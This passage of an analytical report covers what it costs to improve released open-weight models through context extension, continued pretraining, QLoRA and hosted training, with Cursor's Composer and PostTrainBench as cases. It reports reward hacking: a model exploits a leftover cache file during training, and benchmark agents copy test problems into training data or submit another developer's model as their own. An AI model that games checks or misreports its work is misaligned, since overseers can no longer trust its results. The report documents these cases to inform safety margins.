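The comparison is somewhat unfair to position interpolation, because Chen and colleagues had trained it for more steps, with twice as many texts per step. YaRN's 400 steps took 128 chip-hours and cost about $256. The stretched model lost almost six points on MMLU, although Peng and colleagues conclude that YaRN has no downsides. People who have both the original and the stretched weights can avoid that loss by using the stretched model only for long inputs.

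YaRN worked fairly well even without training. In one version, the software stretches positions only as far as the current input requires, so short inputs are unaffected. With this version, LLaMA 7B kept its perplexity of 4.05 at 2,048 tokens and improved to 3.45 at 32,768. A user could therefore get much of the benefit by changing a few lines of code, without changing the weights.

Good perplexity and success at finding a hidden number are weak evidence that a model can combine facts scattered through a long document. Chen and colleagues also tested their extended-context LLaMA 7B on a harder task, summarizing government reports of up to 15,000 tokens. The longer window was useful, but the model still needed training on the task. After training on such reports, it roughly matched specialized models on one measure of overlap with human summaries and did worse on two others.

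### Apertus 1.5

Apertus, a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing center CSCS, is a recent and much larger case. Version 1.0, released in September 2025, had 8B and 70B models that accepted only text. Version 1.5, released in October 2026, also accepts images and audio, can reason at length before answering, and has a context window of 262,144 tokens, four times as long as before.

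According to the *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the team trained the new models from the finished 1.0 checkpoints and reset the training software's other records. Another group with enough computing power could have started from the same published files.

Instead of a projection, Apertus 1.5 uses a separate program that converts each block of 16 × 16 pixels into one of 131,072 codes. The team added these codes to the model's vocabulary as new tokens, so a picture of 512 × 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. The same approach works on other models. In a controlled study that Xu and colleagues describe, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.71 with it on DocVQA, a test of questions about document images.

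The 8B model trained on about 4 trillion further tokens, compared with 15 trillion for version 1.0, and the 70B model on 2 trillion. At the speed of its first stage, the whole 8B run would have taken about 200,000 chip-hours, or $400,000. That is far more than LLaVA cost, but the run also included a lot of new text, mathematics and code. The team then lengthened the context window in four steps, slowing the rotations in the model's position encoding as it did so, and finished with instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and training on preferred answers.

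The table compares the finished models. "Thinking" means that the user has switched on long reasoning, which doesn't change the weights.

| Test | 8B: 1.0 | 8B: 1.5 | 8B: 1.5, thinking | 70B: 1.0 | 70B: 1.5 | 70B: 1.5, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 60.6 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 70.1 | 76.5 | 77.1 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 27.9 | 27.2 | 32.1 | 28.1 | 32.1 | 30.1 |
| School mathematics | 62.7 | 78.5 | 85.7 | 75.1 | 85.0 | 86.4 |
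| MATH-500 | 19.6 | 51.2 | 71.4 | 34.4 | 64.0 | 73.6 |

Mathematics scores rose sharply, by 52 points on MATH-500 for the 8B model with thinking on. Graduate science scores hardly changed and are not far above the 25% that guessing would give. The 8B base model's average on general language tests fell only from 66.9 to 66.6, so learning to handle images and audio did little harm to its language ability.

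Other people could probably get more capability from the same weights. With thinking turned on, the 8B model solved 22.9% of the 2024 AIME problems, while DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, which started from a different base, had solved 55.5%. Xu and colleagues report that Apertus 1.5 is competitive with other fully open models on images but behind specialized vision models at perception.

### Tools and harnesses

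A language model can only produce text, so it needs a harness to use tools. The harness checks the model's output for a request in an agreed format, such as the name of a program and its inputs. It then runs the program, adds the result to the model's context and lets the model continue. This loop may repeat many times, and each result takes up part of the context window. One long web page would have filled LLaMA's 2,048-token window, so a longer window also makes tools more useful.

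Fine-tuning can teach a model to make these requests correctly. After instruction tuning, which included tool use, Apertus 1.5 8B scored 32.2 on BFCL v3, a test of tool calling. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 39.8, and training on preferred answers raised it to 52.9. The team had removed tool tasks from the reinforcement learning because its tool servers were too slow, and the preference training drew on subjects such as code, mathematics and chat. General training seems to have improved tool use by about 20 points. Some of the gain may come from tidier formatting, since a harness can miss a request in the wrong format.

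A final stage, meant to align the 8B model with the project's published charter, lowered the score to 48.2. The team also released the checkpoint from before that stage, so anyone can download the version that is better at using tools.

A better harness can also raise a model's score without changing its weights. Tools, for example, added about five points to gpt-oss-120b's AIME score. Liu and colleagues got a smaller gain on ScienceQA by combining LLaVA with GPT-4. Whenever the two models gave different answers, their software sent both to GPT-4 and prompted it for a final answer. The combination scored 92.5%, compared with 90.9% for LLaVA and 82.7% for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 received no images, but it could reject some of LLaVA's less plausible answers.

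A poor test set-up can also hide an ability. In one series of tests, Apertus 1.5 8B scored 85.5 on the programming test HumanEval with thinking off and 26.2 with it on. Xu and colleagues warn that test software often cuts off a thinking model's answer or fails to find it, which may explain much of the drop.

### Testing for abilities that a model doesn't have yet

Tests limited to the inputs a model accepts on release day cannot measure risks that depend on vision, long documents or tools. Helping someone fix a failed laboratory procedure may require looking at a photograph of the result. Finding a flaw in a large program may require reading more code than the original context window can hold, and then running it. On such tasks, the tested capability *c* may be no better than guessing, while *G* includes everything that a later derivative or harness makes possible.

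Written tests can miss most of the change when a model gains new kinds of input. WMDP is a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Between versions 1.0 and 1.5, the Apertus 8B base model learned to accept pictures and speech, but its WMDP score rose only from 50.2 to 53.2. The small rise is somewhat reassuring about the model's hazardous knowledge, but the test doesn't measure whether accepting pictures makes the model more useful for a dangerous task.

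Before release, a developer can make the most likely additions itself by attaching an image encoder, extending the context window and training the model to use tools, then test the results in several good harnesses. For a large model, this would cost more than the few hundred dollars it cost for LLaMA's derivatives, but still very little compared with pretraining. The results would only be a lower bound on the model's later capability, because encoders and harnesses, like teacher models, continue to improve after release. The margin should therefore be wider for a dangerous task that requires an ability the model lacks than for one the developer can already test fully.

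## Further pretraining by companies and state-linked groups

Most of the projects described so far cost between a few dollars and a few thousand. A company can spend far more on training another developer's model further. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, built two commercial coding models in 2026 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. For the second, Cursor used almost six times as much computing power as Moonshot had used on the original. Military-linked groups in China and the United States have also adapted Meta's Llama models, but they have published much less evidence of what they gained.

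### How continued pretraining works

Continued pretraining uses ordinary documents, as the original pretraining did, whereas fine-tuning uses examples of a task. DeepSeek's distillation set, at 4.3 billion tokens, was large for fine-tuning, but a continued pretraining run may use hundreds of billions. The extra volume lets a model gain knowledge it lacked. A model trained on a programming library's source code, manual and thousands of programs that use it will learn much more about the library than one trained on a few worked answers.

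The main technical difficulty is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually raise it quickly to a peak and then lower it along a curve:

rate at step *t* = low + ½ × (peak − low) × (1 + cos(π*t*/*T*))

*T* is the total number of steps. The learning rate falls from the peak to the low value, which is often a tenth of the peak. If training resumes at that low rate, the model learns slowly. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) studied a remedy called re-warming, which raises the rate before lowering it again.

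*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) found that re-warming makes a model learn the new data faster but also forget more of the old. The usual protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes some of the original training data into the new data. With 25% replay, for example, a run of 200 billion tokens would contain 50 billion old ones. In experiments with small models, re-warming and replay together matched the results of retraining from scratch on all the data, even when the old data were in English and the new data were in German.

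Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private, so outsiders can rarely replay the exact data. They have to substitute similar public text, and they may not notice some of what the model forgets. Such forgetting matters little to someone who wants the model for a single skill.

Meta's Code Llama, released in August 2023, is the best-known early example. Meta resumed training Llama 2 on 500 billion tokens, about 85% of them code and the rest mostly text that helped preserve its language ability. On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, the 7B model's score rose from 12.2 to 33.5, and a further 100 billion tokens of mainly Python code raised it to 38.4. Meta also trained a 7B model from scratch on the same code. By the end, that model predicted code only as well as Code Llama had about halfway through, so starting from Llama 2 saved roughly 240 billion tokens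 of training.

### How Cursor built Composer 2

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming the model underneath. After users spotted references to Kimi, the company confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5 (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, 2026). Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said its access was part of an authorized commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks AI (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Anyone tracking Kimi's derivatives by their public descriptions would have missed this one at launch.

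Kimi K2.5 is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts of which only a few run for each token. It has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active at a time. Moonshot itself made the model by continued pretraining, training its July 2025 model, Kimi K2, on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images.

Cursor compared three open models before choosing one, and the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives results on three tests. The first consists of programming questions whose answers earlier Composer models had needed to look up. The second tests whether the model can reproduce a file after many edits. The third measures the model's error in predicting Cursor's private code, which no outside developer could have trained on.

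| Model | Programming questions (higher is better) | Errors in edited files (lower is better) | Prediction loss on private code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |

DeepSeek V3.2 won two of the three tests. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

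Cursor deliberately ignored tests of the models as coding agents, which use tools to work through a task on their own. It had found that these tests predict the final result less well because reinforcement learning can change agent abilities drastically. In Cursor's own harness, GLM-5 beat Kimi K2.5 on all three agent tests, by 12 points on one of them, so a safety reviewer comparing those scores would have worried more about GLM-5. Cursor didn't publish what GLM-5 would have scored after the same training, so nobody can check its judgment. But if Cursor is right, a developer that sets its safety margin by an agent test is using one of the weaker predictors of how capable a well-funded company could make the model.

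The continued pretraining had three phases:

1. Most of the compute went into a large data mix dominated by code, in sequences of about 32,000 tokens.
2. A shorter phase extended the sequences to about 256,000 tokens, so that the model could work with more of a program at once.
3. A brief round of fine-tuning covered specific coding tasks.

Each doubling of the amount of training reduced the model's loss on Cursor's private code by about the same amount. Cursor has not disclosed how many tokens it used or where the data came from.

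To test whether continued pretraining improves the results of reinforcement learning, Cursor ran a smaller experiment on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. It gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, then the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. *A technical report on Composer 2* concludes that better base knowledge reliably produces a better agent, which is a strong claim to base on three copies of one model. The effect is plausible, though, and it suggests that a developer testing its model with reinforcement learning alone would underestimate how capable the model could become with continued pretraining as well.

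Cursor then trained the model by reinforcement learning, using a variant of GRPO, in copies of real Cursor sessions with the same tools that customers' agents use. The model attempted each task several times, and each attempt had its own virtual machine with a full set of programming software. One of Cursor's computing clusters could manage hundreds of thousands of these machines. When a task outgrew the context window, the model wrote a summary of its progress and continued from that. The final reward also applied to the summaries, so the model learned to keep the information it would need later.

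Few hobbyists could build such a system. Cursor also has its customers' reactions, which no public dataset supplies. Cursor's *Composer* page describes a further method that uses these reactions as rewards and can produce an improved checkpoint several times a day.

### What Cursor gained

Composer 2 came out about two months after Kimi K2.5, and Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that both started from the same Kimi checkpoint. The table gives scores measured in Cursor's harness. CursorBench contains tasks from Cursor engineers' own work, Terminal-Bench contains varied command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual contains reported bugs in public software.

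| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench, version 3 | 36.0 | 61.3 | – |
| CursorBench, version 3.1 (harder) | – | 52.2 | 63.2 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 69.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

Composer 2 gained 25 points over Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench, 14 on Terminal-Bench and almost 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The last gain is doubtful because Moonshot had measured Kimi K2.5 at 73.0 on that test in its own harness. The largest gain was on CursorBench, the test most like Cursor's training tasks, and it was run in a harness that Composer 2, unlike Kimi K2.5, had been trained in. CursorBench is still useful because its typical task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public bug-fixing tests, and comes with a much shorter description of what to do.

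Cursor did not report a score for Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning but without continued pretraining, so the results don't show how much each phase contributed. Further training of the same released weights had raised the Terminal-Bench score by 14 points by March and by 22 points by May.

Cursor got the second improvement partly by making harder problems. Composer 2 had learned to solve most of its training tasks, and a model learns nothing from a task it always solves. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests check the result automatically, so any well-tested program can supply new problems.

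A second change dealt with mistakes inside long attempts. If a model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then recovers, the final reward barely reflects the error. Cursor inserted a hint where the error occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's predictions. It then trained the model to make the improved predictions without the hint.

The harder tasks also led to more elaborate cheating. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out the description of a deleted function. Cursor noticed this with automated monitoring, but a less experienced team might have mistaken it for progress.

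Independent tests support the claim that Composer 2.5 is a strong model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 63 on an index of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 65, both at their highest settings and in their own companies' harnesses. So within about four months of an open model's release, an outside company had brought it close to the best closed coding models then on sale.

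Cursor estimates that its own training accounted for 85% of the total compute behind Composer 2.5, or about 5.7 times the compute used to train the base model. For Composer 2, it had estimated about three quarters of the total, or about three times the base model's compute.

Cursor probably won't keep improving Kimi K2.5 for years. In May it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reported the first result of that partnership in July, and in August Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. By November, Cursor was considering dropping Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026). A company that can spend several times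 as much as a model's developer may soon prefer to build its own base model.

### Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron

Nvidia used continued pretraining for a different purpose in 2025. It wanted a reasoning model that was cheaper to run than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so it searched for simpler replacements for parts of the network and cut the model to 253 billion parameters, which reduced its quality. To restore that quality, Nvidia first trained the smaller network to imitate the original (distillation), then continued pretraining it on 88 billion tokens. *Llama-Nemotron* (Bercovich, Levy et al., 2025) credits a single team with the search, the distillation and the continued pretraining.

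Nvidia next fine-tuned the model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on science questions. The finished model, Llama-Nemotron Ultra, scored 76.0 on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, compared with 71.5 for R1. It passed R1's score only after the reinforcement learning, which used about 140,000 H100 chip-hours, or $280,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

Cursor offers Composer 2.5 only through its own products, whereas Nvidia published Llama-Nemotron's weights. Anyone could then download the improved model without paying for the training and run it on less hardware than the original needed.

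### Military versions of Llama

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on an early 13B version of Llama. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. In a June 2024 paper, the researchers described a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions, and claimed it outperformed some models about 90% as capable as GPT-4.

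The paper shows that researchers linked to the Chinese military could obtain and adapt Llama, which was never in much doubt, but it is poor evidence that they built a powerful military system. The researchers didn't explain how they measured performance or say whether anyone was using the tool, and they trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogues. Joelle Pineau, then a head of AI research at Meta, called that amount "a drop in the ocean". It is close to the 70,000 conversations used to turn LLaMA 13B into Vicuna for about $300, so ChatBIT is better described as ordinary fine-tuning than continued pretraining.

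Meta's license for Llama prohibited military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorized, but it had no means of stopping such use. A few days later, Meta announced that it would let US government agencies and their contractors use Llama for national security work.

On the same day, the American company Scale AI introduced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Defense Department policy. Scale offered it only inside controlled government systems, for purposes such as planning operations. Scale published no test results comparable to Cursor's. Weapons experts told The Intercept that the advice in a sample answer from Scale's advertising was poor. One bad answer doesn't prove the model was useless, but the public evidence for its military value is about as weak as the evidence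 for ChatBIT's. Meta's change of terms affected who could lawfully use Llama but did not affect anyone's technical ability to adapt it.

The public evidence from 2026 concerns commercial adoption and hacking more than military training. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. In the foreword, the two chairmen warn that people can adapt a model, rename it and put it into other products, and that such derivatives are far harder to trace than a piece of equipment. The chairmen were arguing for tighter policy, but the launch of Composer 2 supports this warning.

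The foreword also describes attacks on South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to the public reports it cites, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. The tool is an example of a harness rather than further pretraining, and the foreword's account does not establish that a government was responsible.

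Governments have the means for much larger projects. The Swiss public institutions behind Apertus 1.5 ran one and published the results. A military would have good reasons not to publish such work, so state-linked groups may have achieved more than the modest known cases show.

### What this means for the budget

Cursor has not published the cost of Composer 2.5, but a rough estimate is possible. Pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and token, and Kimi K2 and K2.5 together trained on about 30 trillion tokens:

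6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

An H100 chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 4 million hours for this and cost $8 million. If that was 15% of the total, Cursor's 85% would be about 23 million chip-hours, or $45 million. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, because Cursor used newer chips and reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently.

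The largest budget in the invented example of a margin was $10 million. If a developer had set *B* at $1,000, reasoning that most people who modify models are hobbyists, its margin would have covered the s1 project's final training run but not Nvidia's or Cursor's work. It would also have had little time to correct the mistake, since Composer 2 appeared within about two months of the release.

A group with $45 million could have pretrained a model like Kimi K2.5 for much less than that, at least if it had the staff and data. By Cursor's figures, starting from Kimi saved Cursor only about 15% of the total compute. It also meant Cursor didn't need the time and expertise to build a good base model, which it evidently valued.

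What happens to the derivative afterward seems to me the wrong place to be vague, because it largely decides which budget matters.

Nvidia released the weights of Llama-Nemotron, so its spending raised what a person with almost no budget could do. The gains in Composer 2.5 stay with one identifiable company, which keeps the weights private and controls access to the model. A safety margin should therefore cover at least the improvements that the richest group likely to publish its derivative could make. For a popular model, that group is a company with a data center. A separate estimate should cover how much time and money the release would save groups with similar resources that keep their derivatives private, including militaries.

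A developer can get some evidence for both estimates before release by copying Cursor's small experiment. The developer would continue pretraining the model on documents about the dangerous subject at three levels of compute, apply the same reinforcement learning to each copy, and measure how quickly scores rise with compute. Three points are too few to confidently forecast scores at a hundred times the compute, but a steep rise would be a good reason to widen the margin or withhold the weights.

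## What an improvement costs and who can make it

The computing needed to improve a released model has cost between about $14, for s1's final training run, and perhaps $45 million, for Composer 2.5. Improving a model also takes training data, the skill to use it, and hardware that can run the finished model. For small and medium-sized models, computing is now so cheap that data and skill are usually the bigger obstacles, and AI agents have begun to supply some of the skill.

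### How much memory training takes

Memory largely decides what hardware a person needs. To run a model, a computer has to hold the weights and some working data. Training usually takes much more, because the standard optimizer, Adam, keeps five numbers for every weight:

- the weight itself (2 bytes)
- the gradient, which shows how to change the weight (2 bytes)
- a more precise copy of the weight (4 bytes)
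- a running average of past gradients (4 bytes)
- a running average of their squares (4 bytes)

At 16 bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 GB of memory, more than an 80 GB H100 can hold. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that LLaMA 65B needs more than 780 GB. That is about 12 bytes per parameter, which is the total without the more precise copy of the weights.

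LoRA avoids most of this because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on, so Adam stores nothing for the original weights. At 16 bits each, those weights still take up 14 GB in a 7B model. QLoRA rounds them to 4 bits, which reduces the total to 3.5 GB in theory and about 5 GB in practice. If the add-on has 0.2% as many weights as the model, it takes up only about 0.2 GB, even at 16 bytes per weight.

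The weights in a trained network roughly follow a bell curve, with most close to zero. QLoRA therefore spaces its 16 permitted values so that about the same number of weights round to each. The software converts each layer's weights back to 16 bits when it computes with that layer, and training adjusts only the add-on. QLoRA also compresses the scale factors for each block of weights, which saves about 3 GB on a 65B model.

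The rounding had little effect on test scores. Across LLaMA models from 7B to 65B, QLoRA averaged 53.1 on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 53.0 for 16-bit LoRA. Dettmers and colleagues didn't compare QLoRA with full fine-tuning on the larger LLaMA models, where full fine-tuning would have required more than one server. In a test of following instructions on T5-11B, an older model, full fine-tuning scored 62.0 and QLoRA scored 60.9.

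*FinLoRA* (2024) measured similar memory savings on Llama 3. The table combines figures from both papers with the 112 GB calculated above.

| Model and method | Memory | Hardware that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, full training | 112 GB | Two 80 GB cards |
| Llama 3 8B, LoRA at 16 bits | 31 GB | One 48 GB card |
| Llama 3 8B, QLoRA | 8.3 GB | One 12 GB gaming card |
| LLaMA 33B, QLoRA | Under 24 GB | One 24 GB gaming card |
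| LLaMA 65B, full training | Over 780 GB | Ten 80 GB cards |
| LLaMA 65B, QLoRA | Under 48 GB | One 48 GB card |

Reinforcement learning needs extra memory because the model has to write answers as it trains. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a 4-bit version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B takes up about 18 GB, which leaves plenty of memory for this on one 80 GB GPU.

Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to fine-tune the Guanaco chatbots. The 65B version took 24 hours on one 48 GB GPU, and the 33B version took under 12 hours on a 24 GB gaming GPU. When GPT-4 graded the chatbots' answers to the 80 questions in the Vicuna benchmark, the 65B version got 99.3% of ChatGPT's score and the 33B version got 97.8%.

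As with the other early chatbots, the training improved style more than knowledge. LLaMA 65B's MMLU score fell from 63.4 to 62.2. The training data seem to be the reason, because QLoRA training on FLAN v2, a large collection of older task datasets, raised LLaMA 7B's score from 35.1 to 44.5.

### Prices from 2023 to 2026

The table lists what several improvements cost. Alpaca's total comes from its developers. The price in the last row comes from Huynh's *Tinker Model Pricing* (2026), and the agent's hours and fees come from Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues' *PostTrainBench* (2026). The other figures are the chip-hours each project reported, or an estimate of them for OpenThinker3, multiplied by the usual $2 per chip-hour.

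| Date | Project | Starting model | Improvement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Alpaca | LLaMA 7B | Follows instructions | Under $600, including the teacher's answers |
| May 2023 | Guanaco | LLaMA 65B | Follows instructions | $48 |
| Early 2025 | s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024: 26.7 → 50.0 | $14 |
| March 2025 | Reinforcement learning by Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024: 16.7 → 43.3 | $430 |
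| June 2025 | OpenThinker3 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2025: 8.0 → 53.3 | $3,500 |
| Early 2026 | An AI agent working alone | Gemma 3 4B | Programming: 0 → 37 | $23, including the agent's fees |
| July 2026 | Hosted training on 1,000 long solutions | Qwen3-8B | Not tested | $2.36 per pass |

The improvements are too different to form a single trend, but they give some idea of why prices fell. Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the drop. Rank and colleagues put the rent of an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour in 2026, more than the price assumed here. The H100 is about three times as fast as the A100s used for Alpaca, but the s1 run would have cost only about $40 even on A100s.

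Better methods account for more of the fall in cost than better chips do. QLoRA cut the hardware needed to fine-tune a 65B model from ten cards to one, using the same chips. Researchers are still finding such savings. *AQLoRA* (2026) presents a faster way to fine-tune on older and smaller cards, and acknowledges that the method also makes harmful adaptation cheaper.

Better public data may matter just as much. Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to train LLaMA 65B on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and the resulting chatbot reached 70.7% of ChatGPT's score. Guanaco reached 99.3% with the same model and method but only about 9,000 crowd-sourced conversations.

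Newer models are also easier to improve. Ye and colleagues' 817 examples, for instance, helped Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct far more than they helped the older Qwen1.5-32B. A developer forecasting the gain *G* for its own model should leave this factor out, because the released weights will stay the same. The table therefore probably exaggerates how quickly a given model becomes cheaper to improve.

The AI agent's $23 includes a first attempt that ran out of time, but the other prices leave out failed attempts and experiments, which can cost far more than the final run. Guha and colleagues ran over 1,000 experiments, most with 31,600 examples, before training OpenThinker3. If each example cost as much as in the final run, the experiments would have cost about $92,000 (46,000 chip-hours), compared with $3,500 for the final run. The team published its data and findings, so a budget *B* of $3,500 would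 be enough for others to copy the improvement without repeating the experiments.

### Hosted training services

Training a large model used to require someone who could manage a cluster of chips. Thinking Machines now sells that work as a service called Tinker, released in October 2025 (InfoQ, *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*, 2025). Customers write a short Python program and supply the data, and Tinker assigns the chips and saves the checkpoints. VentureBeat reports that customers can also write their own reinforcement learning methods.

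Moving from a small model to one with 235 billion parameters on Tinker requires changing one line of code. Tinker trains LoRA add-ons rather than whole models, which lets several customers' jobs share the same hardware and should reduce costs, according to The Decoder.

Tinker charges by the token. Its price for Qwen3-8B rose from $0.40 to $0.44 per million tokens in July 2026. At the new price, one pass through DeepSeek's 4.3-billion-token distillation set would cost about $1,900. Huynh, who writes for the cloud company Beam, estimates that training a small model costs two to four times as much on Tinker as on rented chips. Beam has an interest in the comparison, but a markup of that size is plausible for a service that saves its customers so much work.

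Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* points out that the provider of a hosted model can also monitor how customers use it, maintain safeguards and revoke access. Nobody can do this for weights that people have already downloaded.

This control is weak for models that are already public. Customers can download the checkpoints they have trained, according to Sacra's *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure*. Tinker's models include Qwen3, gpt-oss and Kimi K2, whose weights anyone can download. If Thinking Machines banned a customer, the customer could attach the downloaded add-on to a public copy of the model and carry on elsewhere.

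A provider would have much more control if it had not released the weights and did not allow downloads. Thinking Machines suggests hosted fine-tuning as a possible stage between ordinary access and open weights. A developer could then see how much customers improve its model before deciding whether to release the weights. It would learn little about full continued pretraining or about people who avoid monitored services, so the gains it saw would be a lower bound. Thinking Machines skipped this stage with its own model, Inkling, and offered the weights for download and for fine-tuning on Tinker at the same time in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

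### Whether AI agents can do the work

PostTrainBench tests whether an AI agent can improve a base model without human help. The agent gets one of four small models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and must raise the model's score on one of seven tests. It has one H100 GPU, ten hours and internet access, but no starting code or training data. The rules forbid training on the test questions, changing the test software and submitting a different model. Another AI model checks for violations, and a run that breaks the rules gets the base model's original score.

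In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma 3 4B to write programs. Claude's first attempt used 203,000 examples and ran out of time, so it cut the training set to 20,000. It then fixed a loading failure caused by a missing file and trained again on 30,000 examples. Gemma's score rose from 0 to 37.3% in nine hours and twenty minutes, and using Claude cost $4.62.

The table shows the average results across the four models. The November agent system comes from *TrainExplorer* (2026), and the last column gives the scores of the instruction-tuned versions that the models' own developers released.

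| Test | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | Best agent, March 2026 | TrainExplorer, November 2026 | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
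| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

The March result, in which Claude Opus 4.6 raised the score from 7.5 to 23.2, is less impressive than it looks because most of that gain was possible without training. Putting a few examples in the prompt raised the score to 18.1, since many of the base models' failures were answers in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily by fixing such problems, and thought that going much further would take distillation or reinforcement learning.

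By November, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 36.2 and TrainExplorer had scored 39.0. TrainExplorer is a harness in which one agent proposes a change, another carries it out, and a third works out what the change did. It chooses its strategies from a library of over 300 research papers and changes one part of the training at a time. It uses the model GLM-5.2, which scored only 31.7 in Anthropic's ordinary Claude Code harness.

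So agents can now improve small models unaided, though they usually fall short of the developers' own teams. The agents had the advantage of training each model for a single test, whereas the developers wanted models that were good at many things. But the agents had only ten chip-hours, and developers use thousands for this stage. A narrow improvement may be enough for someone who wants a single dangerous skill.

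The agents' results also need checking. Rank and colleagues found 23 suspected violations in one group of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 in 84 runs, and once copied test problems into the training data and renamed the functions. After several failed attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's own instruction-tuned model instead of one it had trained. A person who relied on such an agent could get a high score but a model that was no better.

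The ability to automate post-training will probably keep spreading. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate many practice tasks, so that developers can train the ability into a model instead of relying on a better harness. If an open-weight model learned to do this work well, nobody could take the model away from the people who had downloaded it.

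### Very large models and specialized subjects

The largest open models remain hard to fit on ordinary hardware. Kimi K2.5 uses only a small part of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token, but the next token may need a different part, so all of them should be in fast memory. At 4 bits per parameter, they take up 520 GB, which requires at least seven 80 GB cards, not counting working space. Full training at 16 bytes per parameter would take over 200 of these cards.

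Renting eight cards at $2 an hour each costs $128 for an eight-hour day and about $140,000 for a year of continuous use. Many people could afford a day, but only an organization or a wealthy individual could afford to run the model for a long project. Training a model to reason also makes it more expensive to run, because it writes more tokens. R1 wrote about twelve times as many tokens per competition problem as GPT-4o did.

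Specialized data can cost much more than the computing. Mathematics has thousands of public problems with known answers, but many practical skills have nothing similar. If an expert charged $100 to write and check each example, 1,000 examples would cost $100,000, about 7,000 times as much as s1's final training run. A teacher model could write the examples for far less, though someone would still have to check the facts. About half of the solutions in s1's training data had wrong answers and the training still worked, but false facts about a laboratory procedure would probably do more harm.

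Good tests are scarce for the same reason. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Avijit Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, 2026) explains that someone has to define tasks that reflect expert knowledge, score them reliably and check that the results support the conclusions. The agents in PostTrainBench got a finished test with every assignment. An agent or a person without one can train many versions of a model cheaply but has no good way to tell which is best.

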